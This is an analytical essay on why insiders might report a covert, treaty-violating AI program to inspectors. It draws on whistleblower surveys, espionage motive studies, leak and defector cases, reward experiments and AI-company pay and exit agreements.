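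Some inspectors general told MSPB how hard anonymity is to keep. One said that wrongdoers often use circumstantial evidence to work out who made a report. Another advised against reporting anonymously if the employee has already complained to management or if only a handful of people know the facts. This office argued that letting investigators release the name is better in that situation, because the employee can then prove that managers who retaliated knew who had reported them. Both conditions hold for the researcher, who has already asked her manager about the log. But the advice depends on having a court or board that would hear her complaint, and she may not have one.

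A third office suggested a method that would suit an inspectorate better. The employee reports anonymously, gives details that many people know, and lists several colleagues, including herself, for investigators to interview. If the investigation later uses something only she knew, she appears to have answered a question she couldn't refuse. The compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose would provide the same cover without an initial report, since inspectors would question everyone, but the cover would still be weak in a group of eight.

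About three-quarters of the people in Herbig's post-1990 group passed on information before the authorities stopped them, so a report can get out even when $q$ is high. Herbig's data can't show how high $q$ is, because it leaves out people who were never caught. But a person who expects to be caught afterwards may decide not to start.

### Fear, or the belief that nobody will act?

Among federal employees who saw wrongdoing in 1992 and didn't report it, 59% said they thought nobody would correct it, while 33% feared retaliation at work, which suggests that fear was not the main deterrent. Only 10% thought that nothing *could* be done, so the doubt was mostly about whether the people in charge were willing to act, rather than whether they were able to.

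Fear may have been as common as the belief that reporting was futile, or more common. MSPB offered one answer about futility, which 59% chose, but several about fear. Besides the fear that 33% reported, 28% said that reporting was too great a risk for them, and 20% feared that someone would reveal their identity. People could choose more than one answer, so the share with at least one of these three fears could be anything from 33% to 81%.

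Other surveys differ on whether fear or futility is the main reason for silence. In the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *The Sound of Silence*, 54% of Canadian public servants who kept quiet about harassment thought speaking up would make no difference, and 45% feared reprisal. For Norway, *HR Internal Investigations 2026*, a legal guide by Talén, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), cites 2018 research in which fear of consequences was the main reason. But Trygstad found that 30% of silent Norwegian witnesses thought a report would be futile and only 12% thought it would ruin their career prospects. Futility was a more common reason in Norway than in the other three countries, although retaliation was rarest there. This is consistent with the idea that making reporters safer leaves futility as the main reason for silence.

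In the federal figures, reporting also rose along with retaliation, which counts against a simple link between fear and silence. Between 1983 and 1992, the share of identified reporters who described reprisals or threats rose from 24% to 37%, while the share of witnesses who reported rose from 30% to 50%. Fear could still have held some people back, since the stronger law Congress passed in between and agencies' encouragement to raise problems may have increased reporting.

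When MSPB asked all employees in 2010 what would affect a future decision to report wrongdoing, 54% cited the belief that nobody would stop it and 37% cited the risk of suspension, demotion or dismissal. MSPB concluded that action on a report matters more to employees than fear of the consequences. Its data only partly support this, because in a separate question nearly equal shares called it very important that someone would correct the problem (57%) and that they would be protected from reprisal (59%).

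Fear and futility also combine to keep people silent. In the inequality, futility is a low $p$ and fear is a large $qP$. Someone who says she stayed silent because nobody would have acted usually means that reporting wasn't worth the trouble or the risk. Without that trouble or risk, even a slim chance of success might have been enough. But people will accept more risk when more is at stake. In the 1992 survey, 78% of the small group who saw a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35% of those who saw someone use an official position for personal gain.

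Fear of punishment and the belief that reporting is futile would both be stronger deterrents in a covert AI program than in any of these surveys. The federal employees mostly feared bad appraisals and coldness from colleagues, so the surveys can't rule out that fear would be the main deterrent when the penalty is prison. The researcher would also have good reason to think a report futile, since under the draft treaty her own government might be able to block the resulting inspection.

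Legal protections help only people who know about them and trust them. In 1992, 23% of federal witnesses thought their rights would help them much if someone retaliated. Those who did were no more likely to report than others, unless they also knew a lot about their rights. Scepticism was reasonable, since 45% of the people who took action against a reprisal said it got them into more trouble, and 9% said that management withdrew the reprisal.

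An inspectorate may find it easier to show that it acts on reports than to convince the researcher that she will be safe. MSPB urges agencies to tell employees what came of their reports. An inspectorate could rarely do that, because any message to the researcher might expose her. She would have to judge whether it acts on reports from what she could learn about inspections elsewhere.

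## Why do people spy against their own country or defect?

Some people have risked decades in prison, or execution, to give their country's secrets to a foreign state. Among Americans known to have spied or leaked since 1990, money was the most common main motive, followed closely by loyalty to another country or to a cause. These cases resemble the exposure of a covert AI program more than most workplace reports do, because the material is secret and the penalties are severe. They resemble it less in purpose, since few spies are trying to make their government keep an agreement.

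### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Intelligence officers often sort motives with the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego. It is usually traced to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who ran agents in Tokyo while posing as a journalist and defected to the United States in 1979. Recruiters use it as a checklist, working out which of the four would motivate a particular person and then using it.

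In the inequality $pB + R + C > L + qP$, money and flattery are part of the reward, $R$. Ideology raises $B$, the good that the person expects to do, and $C$, the relief of conscience. The inequality has no term for coercion, because a blackmailer adds a penalty for staying silent, which it doesn't include.

Suppose a second researcher on the covert program resents his manager for taking credit for his work and promoting somebody else. According to the MICE scheme, he should be open to a foreign officer who praises his talent or offers him the money he thinks he is owed. The scheme is less useful for predicting whether he would approach anyone unprompted.

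In 2013 Randy Burkett, writing in a CIA journal, proposed an alternative to MICE based on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. These hold that people tend to return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, stay consistent with earlier commitments, go along with people they like, and copy what others do. As Herbig summarises the argument, a recruiter does the target a small favour, the target feels obliged to return it, and the exchanges can grow until they include secrets, though the target may never notice a point at which they decided to spy.

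One of her cases fits this pattern well. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese official, met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, at their country club. Fondren was trying to start a consulting business, and Kuo became its first and only client. Between 1997 and 2008, Fondren wrote 30 opinion papers for $800 to $1,500 each. After he returned to government work in 2001, some of the papers included classified information. Kuo also befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas, and let him believe that his information was going to Taiwan.

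Burkett's framework suggests that recruiting the aggrieved researcher would also start slowly. A recruiter might invite him to give a talk, pay him for a report on published work, and only later ask about something unpublished. An inspectorate could openly use some of the same principles. If every employee visits the inspectors and checks a declaration, correcting one is a small step that colleagues may also be taking. But a theory of recruitment can't explain volunteers, who outnumber recruits in the American data.

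### What the American cases show

Herbig's 209 cases come mostly from press accounts, biographies and other published sources. They include some people who were never convicted, such as those who defected or died first. Over many years, several coders used a detailed codebook to record each person's motives and choose a main one when there was more than one. Herbig calls this ranking a subjective judgment. She considers evidence from the time of the crime more accurate than what offenders say once caught, but for some people only the later account is available.

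The table groups people by when they began spying. The last column, calculated from her counts, includes everyone for whom a motive played any part, so one person can appear in several rows.

| Motive | Main motive, 1947–79 (68 people) | Main motive, 1980–89 (74 people) | Main motive, 1990–2015 (67 people) | Any part, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% | 45% |
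| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 7% | 9% | 10% | 33% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% | 27% |

How common a motive appears depends on how it is counted. Ego was the main motive for one person out of 67 but played some part for 18. Herbig's own summary gives 28% for money and 22% for divided loyalties since 1990, but those are shares of all 134 motives that the coders recorded, not of people. Most people had more than one motive. Of the 22 who had only one, nine acted from divided loyalties and seven for money.

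Motives also overlap. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of Soviet agents to the KGB, first wanted $50,000 to pay his debts. He later said he did it because the money showed that he "was not a failure". A psychiatrist who interviewed three other spies who had wanted money concluded that the deeper motive was usually fear of failure, which researchers coding motives from newspaper reports would have trouble seeing.

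Money's share has fallen since the 1980s partly because that decade was unusual. Many young enlisted servicemen tried to sell secrets then, and the authorities stopped 39% of the decade's offenders before they passed anything on. Later offenders also include more leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export rules. Herbig attributes the rise in divided loyalties partly to this broader definition of espionage, as well as to easier foreign travel and communication and more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs.

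Of the 66 people since 1990 whose route into spying is known, 39 (about 60%) volunteered. Of the 50 whose payment is known, 34 (68%) received nothing. Across all three periods, 94 people went unpaid, but about half of them (46) were caught before they could collect, so being unpaid doesn't imply idealism. Another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and didn't ask for money.

Herbig defines "divided loyalties" as commitment to another country *or cause* ahead of the United States. The category includes supporters of terrorist groups and a couple who spied for Cuba for three decades because they believed in its revolution. It could also include an American who put preventing an AI catastrophe above her government's orders. The researcher with the training log could therefore be put in the same category as the rival state's agents, even without ever having wanted to help that state.

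Disgruntlement means resentment over how an employer or colleagues treated the person. It was the only motive for just 11 of the 209 people, so the researcher who lost his promotion would usually need a second one. The researcher with the log objects to what the program is doing rather than how it treats her. If her manager punishes her for asking about the discrepancy, she will have both complaints. Coders might then record her motive as disgruntlement, or as recognition if she gave interviews, because they had no category for conscience.

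Defection appears in these records mainly as an escape. Eight of the 142 people who began spying before 1990 fled to the country they had spied for before anyone could prosecute them, and nobody in the later group did. Levchenko, by contrast, said he had lost faith in the Soviet system before he left. He left a wife and son behind, and a Soviet court later sentenced him to death in his absence. An offer of asylum would probably matter to an insider in a covert AI program more as protection after speaking out than as a motive for doing so.

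### People who leaked

Leakers give secrets to the public or to people in their own country, so they are closer than most spies to insiders who might expose a covert AI program. Herbig lists seven leakers in a separate table, plus Edward Snowden, whom she leaves out of her statistics because no court has tried him. She doesn't tabulate their motives, but she discusses each case and names three that recur: objecting to something they saw at work, enjoying the role of expert, and wanting to help people.

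| Leaker | What they disclosed, and to whom | Motives Herbig names |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Franklin | Intelligence on Iran and Iraq, to two lobbyists | Objection, expert role |
| Matthew Diaz | Names of Guantánamo detainees, to a civil-rights lawyer | Objection, helping |
| Shamai Leibowitz | FBI transcripts from the Israeli embassy, to a blogger | Objection, expert role |
| Chelsea Manning | War logs and diplomatic cables, to WikiLeaks | Objection, helping |
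| Stephen Kim | Intelligence on North Korea, to a television reporter | Expert role, helping |
| John Kiriakou | A CIA officer's identity and interrogation methods, to reporters | Objection, expert role |
| Donald Sachtleben | Details of a foiled bomb plot, to a news agency reporter | Expert role |

Five of the seven objected to a government policy or action, and money isn't among the common motives. Seven cases are far too few for percentages, but they suggest that people who disclose secrets at home have different motives from people who sell them abroad.

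Diaz's case is the most like exposing a treaty violation, because he believed his government was defying a legal ruling. He was a Navy lawyer who arrived at Guantánamo in 2004, a week after the Supreme Court ruled that detainees there could challenge their detention in court. The Pentagon refused to give the detainees' names to lawyers who wanted to represent them. On his last day at the base, Diaz cut a list of 551 detainees to the size of index cards, hid it inside a valentine, and mailed it to a civil-rights lawyer.

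The lawyer was already suing for those names. She suspected she had no right to see the list and gave it to the court, and the judge alerted the FBI. Investigators traced Diaz through computer records and fingerprints, and a court martial sentenced him to six months in prison and dismissal from the Navy. By following the rules, the lawyer had greatly raised his chance of identification, $q$. An inspectorate that had to forward reports to the accused government could raise $q$ for its sources in the same way.

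Diaz told the court martial that he still thought the government's treatment of the detainees was illegal, but that he was ashamed of having sent the list anonymously. Anonymity may therefore have a drawback that the inequality does not show. It lowers $q$, but for some people it may also reduce the relief of conscience, $C$, because they feel they should have put their name to what they did.

### From grievance to act

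Many people have grievances or debts but never give away a secret. In 2015, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers tried to explain why some people do with a "critical path" that starts with predispositions, such as poor social skills or a history of breaking rules. Stressors follow, either personal, like a divorce, or professional, like a demotion or even a promotion. The person then begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation ignores this or handles it badly. Each step makes a hostile act more likely, though most people leave the path before the end.

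Herbig's records give some support to the idea that espionage follows a build-up and then a trigger. About 33% of the 209 spies had reported trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying, and 10% had marital problems. A conflict with someone or at work seems to have triggered the espionage for 8%, and an immediate financial crisis seems to have done so for another 8%. Much of this information is missing, so the true figures could be higher. There is also no comparison group, so the records can't show whether spies had more debts or worse marriages than colleagues who stayed loyal.

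In the critical path model, losing the promotion is a stressor for the aggrieved researcher. His risk rises if he already resents authority, starts quarrelling in meetings and gets a reprimand instead of a hearing. It falls if his manager takes the complaint seriously or friends support him. Treating staff well may therefore be the easiest way for a government to prevent leaks from a covert program.

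The path is less informative about the researcher with the log. She may have no history of trouble, and her only "concerning behaviour" may be asking why two numbers don't match. A security officer could read her question as an early warning, and in a sense it is one. But the usual remedy is to fix the problem that upset the employee, which here would mean stopping the illegal training run.

Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy?*, attributes spying to a troubled personality, an acute personal crisis, and an easy opportunity. Traits such as thrill-seeking or a sense of entitlement are dangerous unless they are balanced by others, such as a calm temperament or a strong sense of responsibility. People with the dangerous traits tend to have more crises, and a foreign intelligence officer who notices a crisis may try to make it worse. Part of the evidence comes from Project Slammer, in which US intelligence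 researchers interviewed more than 40 imprisoned spies.

This account fits the aggrieved researcher well if he is also vain or impulsive. William Kampiles, a former CIA watch officer, said he spied partly to get back at a supervisor who hadn't supported his early move out of an entry-level job. After Ames's arrest, the CIA asked 1,790 randomly chosen employees what makes people likely to spy. They ranked a group of emotional problems first: instability linked to ambition, anger and a wish for revenge, feeling unrecognised, and loneliness. The survey measured employees' beliefs about spies, not the traits of spies themselves.

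In her companion essay on leakers, Wilder argues that attention is often their main reward. A spy's handler calms him down and discourages him from showing off, whereas a leaker's online audience encourages it. If she is right, the aggrieved researcher would prefer a newspaper or a website to an inspectorate that promised to keep his name secret. A confidential channel might therefore put off people who mainly want to be noticed, which would help an inspectorate decide which reports to believe.

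She treats conscience less thoroughly. The essay on leakers describes a crisis of conscience as something that a vulnerable person "perceives" and that websites seeking leaks may exploit. That surely happens, but a sane and well-informed engineer could also perceive one because their government is breaking a treaty.

Both essays set altruistic spies aside. Wilder accepts that some spies are genuinely heroic and says their personalities and crises differ from those of other spies, but she doesn't describe them. In her account, intelligence officers identify them by comparing a source's stated motives with what he gains from spying. Officers make this assessment of their own sources, so the people they call heroic are mostly those who betray some other government.

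### Who is missing from the records

Almost everything known about spies' motives comes from people who were caught, as Wilder points out. This probably makes money look more important than it is. Payments and meetings leave traces, and 21% of the 209 offenders Herbig studied showed unexplained wealth while they were spying. Someone who hands over a single file out of conviction and takes no payment leaves investigators much less to find. The size of this bias is unknown because nobody can count the spies who were never caught.

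Accounts of motive also change after an arrest, and both sides have reasons to slant them. Stephen Kim told the FBI that the reporter had exploited his vanity, and his prosecutor said he acted from ego and ambition. John Kiriakou at first called the CIA's waterboarding torture but defended it as productive. Once in prison, he described himself as having blown the whistle on it. His later view may well have been sincere, but it isn't good evidence of why he emailed an officer's name to a reporter.

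Spying is also so rare that a profile built from known cases would mostly pick out loyal people. Wilder counts 20 American espionage arrests in 1984 and 1985, when arrests were unusually frequent, and 1,220,678 active top-secret clearances in 2015. If a test flagged 18 of 20 spies and only 1% of loyal employees, then in a group of 1.22 million people that included 20 spies, it would flag 18 spies and about 12,200 loyal employees. About one in 680 of the people flagged would be a spy.

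Most people with clearances never learn of anything they think their government must be stopped from doing. The rarity of spying among them is therefore very weak evidence about $s$, the chance that someone who knows of a violation reports it, and doesn't show that insiders would hardly ever report a covert AI program.

### Two physicists who spied from conviction

Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs both gave the Soviet Union secrets of the American atomic bomb. Neither is in Herbig's data, because her cases start in 1947, after both men had begun spying, and Fuchs was a British citizen. Both men are useful examples here because they were scientists on a secret weapons project who seem to have acted mainly on political beliefs.

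Hall was 18 when he joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944, straight from Harvard. That autumn, on leave in New York, he and his former roommate Saville Sax looked for a way to contact Soviet intelligence. Nobody had recruited him. He later passed on information about implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core. American codebreakers later read Soviet cables that pointed to him, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. He was never charged, because he admitted nothing and using the cables in court would have revealed that the United States could read them. His role became widely known only in the 1990s.

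In a statement published in 1997, Hall said he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb might lead to, especially if a depression followed the war. At first he had planned only to contact the Soviets briefly and tell them that the project existed. He also admitted that he had been far too sure of himself at 19 and had misjudged the Soviet state. Hall was explaining a decision he had made half a century earlier, and people's later accounts of their motives are less reliable.

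Fuchs was a committed communist before he had access to secrets. He joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. In 1941, when he started work on the British bomb project, he made contact with Soviet intelligence through a fellow exile. He kept spying at Los Alamos and then at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre, until 1949. He confessed in January 1950 and was sentenced to 14 years in prison, the maximum for giving secrets to a country that was an ally at the time. He served nine years and then moved to East Germany.

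In his confession, Fuchs said he kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, and he called this "controlled schizophrenia". By then he had come to doubt Soviet policy and felt an obligation to his colleagues at Harwell. The losses in $L$ may therefore keep growing after a disclosure if the person stays and continues to deceive people he likes.

The models of grievance and crisis don't fit Hall and Fuchs well. Hall had no known quarrel with the laboratory, and persecution had shaped Fuchs's politics years before he had any secrets to give. A recruiter using MICE would have classified both men under ideology, but both made the first approach.

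Hall and Fuchs are seriously flawed analogies for an insider under a treaty, because they helped a second country build the weapon, whereas an insider who reports to an inspectorate wants a program to stop. Under the draft treaty that difference could shrink, because the rival government would also see the report. If the researcher's log revealed how the model was trained, she might unintentionally help the rival catch up. Since she might dread that result, which Hall wanted, an inspectorate that needs her evidence would do well to ask only for what proves the violation.

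Money seems to have mattered little to either man. Hall is not known to have asked for any, and Fuchs said he once took £100 as a token of his commitment to the cause. A large reward for reporting would probably not have changed what they did.

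## Would money move an AI researcher to speak?

Money does seem to bring out more reports of ordinary fraud, even if it meant little to Hall and Fuchs. But a leading AI company may pay a researcher more in a year than many whistleblowers ever receive for reporting. Speaking out could cost her several years of that pay, so money is more likely to be a reason for her to keep quiet.

### Where rewards bring out reports

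The best-known evidence that rewards encourage whistleblowing comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The False Claims Act often applies in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. It lets a person who reveals fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

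Dyck and colleagues tested several other explanations. Healthcare had fewer frivolous lawsuits, whereas it should have had more if rewards merely encouraged people to make things up. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, but the healthcare effect was about as large after accounting for this.

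The comparison is still between industries, and the sample had only 27 cases of employee whistleblowing to examine closely. Healthcare workers may also care more about the people fraud hurts. Federal employees in the 1992 survey were much more willing to report dangers to public health than other kinds of wrongdoing, although they would get no share of any money recovered.

Whistleblower rewards can be very large. Three of the healthcare-style lawsuits in the sample had settled, and they paid the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waits of five to ten years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, began its reward program later and had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people by mid-2025, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The average is about $5 million per person, but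 a few huge awards, including one of $279 million in 2023, pull it up.

These totals can't show how many of the recipients would have reported without a reward. Researchers interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act, and all of them said that money hadn't been their motive. They had an obvious reason to say so. But Bankhead (2010) reported that many also felt the payment didn't match what they had sacrificed, which suggests that they hadn't done well out of it.

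Without a reward law, it is hard to profit from exposing wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues describe Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, who tried betting against its shares until he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to a professional short seller, a law firm, a newspaper and the government, but received only a small consulting contract from the law firm.

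### When a reward weakens the moral motive

ASIS International (2018) describes a theory called motivational crowding, in which a large reward replaces a person's moral reason for reporting with a financial one. Someone who then learns that her case won't qualify for the reward may be less willing to report than if nobody had mentioned money. The researcher with the training log could easily be in this position, since her own government might block the inspection that would prove her right.

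In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees to compare rewards with legal protection, a duty to report and penalties for silence. Offering money sometimes reduced reporting, mainly when people already thought the misconduct morally outrageous, which made a reward unnecessary or even harmful. Money mattered more when the misconduct troubled people less. Respondents also expected rewards to sway others more than themselves, which the paper calls a "holier-than-thou effect".

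That pattern suggests that a reward would do least to motivate the insider who most fears ASI. It might do more to motivate a colleague who sees the false declaration as a paperwork offence. However, the pattern is based only on what people said they would do.

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran an experiment with money at stake, assigning 471 participants at a Californian university to be managers, employees or members of the public. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by breaking the law. This benefited the employees but took money from six members of the public. Each employee had to say in advance whether they would report the manager for it. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

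Butler and colleagues gave the employee a $5 reward for reporting in half of the conditions. They also varied whether the public knew that the law-breaking cost them money, and whether the public could send the reporter a smiling or frowning face.

| Condition | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its losses, faces allowed | 9% | 40% |
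| Public aware of its losses, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its losses, faces allowed | 18% | 57% |

The reward worked well in every condition but one. The public did not look down on paid informers, and employees did not hold back for fear of disapproval, though Butler and colleagues had expected both. Members of the public sent no frowning faces to whistleblowers who had received a reward.

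Rewards had no effect when the public knew about the harm but couldn't judge the reporter. This exception is awkward for an inspectorate, because a confidential channel in a country that already fears ASI would resemble that condition. The employees may have felt a stronger moral pull to report when the victims knew what was happening, and the money may have displaced it. But each figure in the table is based on only 20 to 34 people, and Butler and colleagues admit that they can only guess at the cause.

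A field experiment in Afghanistan is closer to a covert program in one important way, because participants could harm their own coworkers by reporting them. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, had interviewers phone 2,040 employees of the education ministry, in 151 schools, and ask which colleagues had been absent. The interviewers told some employees that the ministry might see their answers and punish the absentees, and promised others that it wouldn't. Within each group, half could earn money for every absence they reported.

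When reporting couldn't harm colleagues, the reward raised the share of people who reported someone, from 6% to 12%. The same reward cut the share from 15% to 10% when colleagues might suffer, so the amount of money can't explain the difference. Fiorin concludes that many employees wanted to reduce absence but thought it wrong to take money for hurting a colleague. In later interviews, 42% thought unpaid reporting was wrong and 69% had reservations about paid reporting. The reward reduced reporting only in schools where most staff objected to paid reports.

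Missing school is a trivial offence compared with a secret training run, and Fiorin's respondents faced no risk of prison. But exposing the run could do the researcher's colleagues far more harm than a report of absence. She might be able to live with harming them if it stopped something dangerous, but that could be much harder if she had accepted several million dollars for it. A larger reward, $R$, can therefore reduce the relief of conscience, $C$.

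A government would also respond to the reward. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model in which a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. Managers are still willing to tell workers when rewards are moderate, but very large rewards can make them withhold the problem. In a covert program, this would mean tighter compartmentation and fewer people able to notice a violation.

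### What a frontier researcher has to lose

In Butler's experiment, the reward was twice the cost of reporting. An inspectorate would need a lot of money to offer an AI researcher the same ratio.

Leading AI companies pay much of their staff's income in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. An employee typically receives a large award on joining, which vests, or becomes hers, in instalments over about four years. If she leaves, she normally loses whatever hasn't vested. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. By comparison, salaries for a group of OpenAI's technical staff averaged about $292,000 in visa filings from early 2025 collected by Business Insider.

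Suppose the researcher works for a company with pay like this, which runs the covert program for the state. She has two years of equity still to vest at $1.5 million a year. If she reports the training run, she loses those shares and expects to spend two years out of work. The part of her loss, $L$, that can be counted in money is

$$L = 2 \times \$1.5\text{m} + 2 \times \$0.292\text{m} \approx \$3.6\text{m}$$

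A reward of $3.6 million would cover this if it were certain and immediate, but whistleblower rewards are neither. If she has a chance $k$ of being paid after $t$ years, and values money a year from now at a fraction $1/(1+d)$ of money today, then the reward she needs is

$$W = \frac{L\,(1+d)^t}{k}$$

With a one-in-four chance of payment, the award needed, $W$, is about $14 million. Adding a five-year wait at a discount rate $d$ of 5% raises it to about $18 million. The average SEC award would fall well short, although the three awards in Dyck's sample would be enough. These figures don't account for prison or exile, and money is of little use to a prisoner who can't access it.

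The reward needed varies enormously with who the insider is. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. If he gave up half of that, then at the same odds and delay he would need a reward of about $640 million, more than twice the SEC's record. The median American electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024, so $1 million would replace 16 years of wages. Rewards would therefore tempt the electrician who noticed the warehouse's power use far more than the researcher who knows what the power is for, but the electrician's evidence is weaker.

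High pay can also make a person freer to speak. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of their shares to investors. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose a job. Her main deterrent is the money she hasn't received yet, so the deterrent should weaken as her shares vest and she sells them.

The example probably overstates the loss under a treaty. AI companies' shares are expensive partly because investors expect much more powerful systems, and an agreement to stop building them would make the shares worth less. A state laboratory might not offer shares. On the other hand, if the company's value depends on the hidden program, she would know that exposing it would hurt every colleague who holds shares.

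### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

For a time, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign extremely broad secrecy and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Journalists revealed the practice in May 2024. Bullock and Arnold explain that anyone who signed would have had to avoid criticising the company indefinitely, even over facts that were already public.

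Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who had left that April, refused to sign. He believed he was giving up shares worth about $1.7 million, some 85% of his family's wealth. His choice shows that a person with strong fears about AI may accept a very large loss to stay free to speak. It is unclear how common such people are, since nobody knows how many others signed because they needed the money or because they had nothing to say.

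OpenAI apologised within days, promised not to enforce the terms and released former employees from them, so Kokotajlo kept his shares. A few weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

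Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law that had allowed it to propose the agreements, so another company could try the same thing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in Congress in 2025, would make it impossible to sign away the right to report. It would also protect people who report a specific danger to public safety, even when no law has been broken. California passed a narrower law that September, which protects some safety staff at the largest AI developers.

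These changes mostly help people who want to speak to their own government or employer. The federal bill covers disclosures to US officials and to the employer, so it probably wouldn't cover the researcher's visit to an international inspectorate. Letting her keep her vested shares also wouldn't protect the $3 million she has yet to earn. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further on paper because its ban on retaliation includes "loss of benefits", though it doesn't mention shares.

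### Payment from abroad

A reward from a foreign government or an international body would raise a problem that the American programs don't have. Scher and colleagues concede that it may look like paying citizens to defect, but in their notes on verifying research bans they still suggest that states could interview researchers and offer asylum and financial incentives to any who blow the whistle.

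Foreign money would change more than $R$ in the researcher's calculation. It would probably raise the penalty, $P$, because a payment makes it easier for a prosecutor to present her as a spy. Refusing the money might not help much, since the prosecutor could still argue that she had acted in the hope of being paid. Spending any of it at home would raise $q$, the chance that she is identified. The payment could also lower $p$, the chance that anyone believes her and acts, because her government would say that the rival had bought her testimony.

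The researcher may also dislike being paid to speak. Many of the teachers in Fiorin's study disliked being paid to report colleagues, even with their own ministry's support. She would be paid for exposing both her colleagues and her country, possibly by the rival her manager warned her about. None of these experiments had a foreign payer, so how much more she would dislike foreign money is a guess.

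Governments sometimes openly offer money for information. Fiorin notes that in 2020 the United States texted phones in Russia and Iran, offering rewards for information about hackers meddling in American elections. A message like that reaches people who would never have sought out a foreign official, but it also lets their government describe anyone who replies as a paid agent.

Scientists have accepted foreign money without that stigma. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which foreign governments funded from 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. But Russia had agreed to the arrangement, and the center paid the scientists to do research rather than to inform on anyone. A government hiding an AI program would have strong reason to forbid its staff from taking the inspectorate's money, whatever it had agreed to in the treaty.

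## What moved scientists who exposed their own country's secret weapons programs?

The best-known people to expose their own country's secret weapons programs mostly said they acted from conscience or for their country's good. But several had worked on the weapons for a decade or more, so their objections alone don't explain why they acted when they did. Usually something else had happened too, such as a promise of safety, a first trip abroad or the loss of a job.

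Five cases between 1986 and 1995 are the closest historical comparison to an insider exposing a covert AI program, because each involved a secret that a government considered vital. The comparison is still loose, since only two of the five states were clearly breaking a treaty and not all five people were scientists.

### The five cases

Chang Hsien-yi was an army colonel and deputy director of the institute that secretly worked on Taiwan's nuclear weapons. He was a CIA informant from 1984 until the agency got him out of Taiwan in January 1988. Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Biopreparat, a network of Soviet laboratories that developed biological weapons under civilian cover. He defected to Britain in October 1989. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave his photographs of the plant to a London newspaper in 1986.

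Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at a secret Moscow laboratory. He hinted at its work in a newspaper in 1991, and in 1992 he revealed that Russia was developing a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 and answered questions from United Nations inspectors.

| Person | Own explanation | What else was in play | What set off the act | Whom they told | Was the state breaking a treaty? |
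|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | Fear of war with China and of ambitious politicians | CIA recruitment and promises of safety | A CIA approach in 1980 | The CIA | Probably |
| Pasechnik | Horror at the work | Little is known | His first permitted trip abroad | The British government | Yes |
| Vanunu | The public should know | Left-wing politics, perhaps a lost job | Leaving the plant and meeting a journalist | Two newspapers | No |
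| Mirzayanov | Danger to the public, broken promises to disarm | Democratic politics, dismissal | Rebuffs from his superiors | His institute, then the press | Disputed |
| Kamel | Saddam was ruining Iraq | A family feud, fear, ambition | A quarrel with Saddam's son Uday | Jordan, UN inspectors, Western intelligence | Yes |

The Soviet program violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had banned such work since 1975. Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council had ordered it to give up its weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel never joined the nuclear treaty, so the secret program Vanunu exposed did not violate it.

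Taiwan had ratified the treaty but wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly, without keeping a stockpile. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) records that it had also promised Washington in 1976 not to extract plutonium from spent fuel. The secret plant that Chang exposed would have broken such commitments, according to a brief report in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

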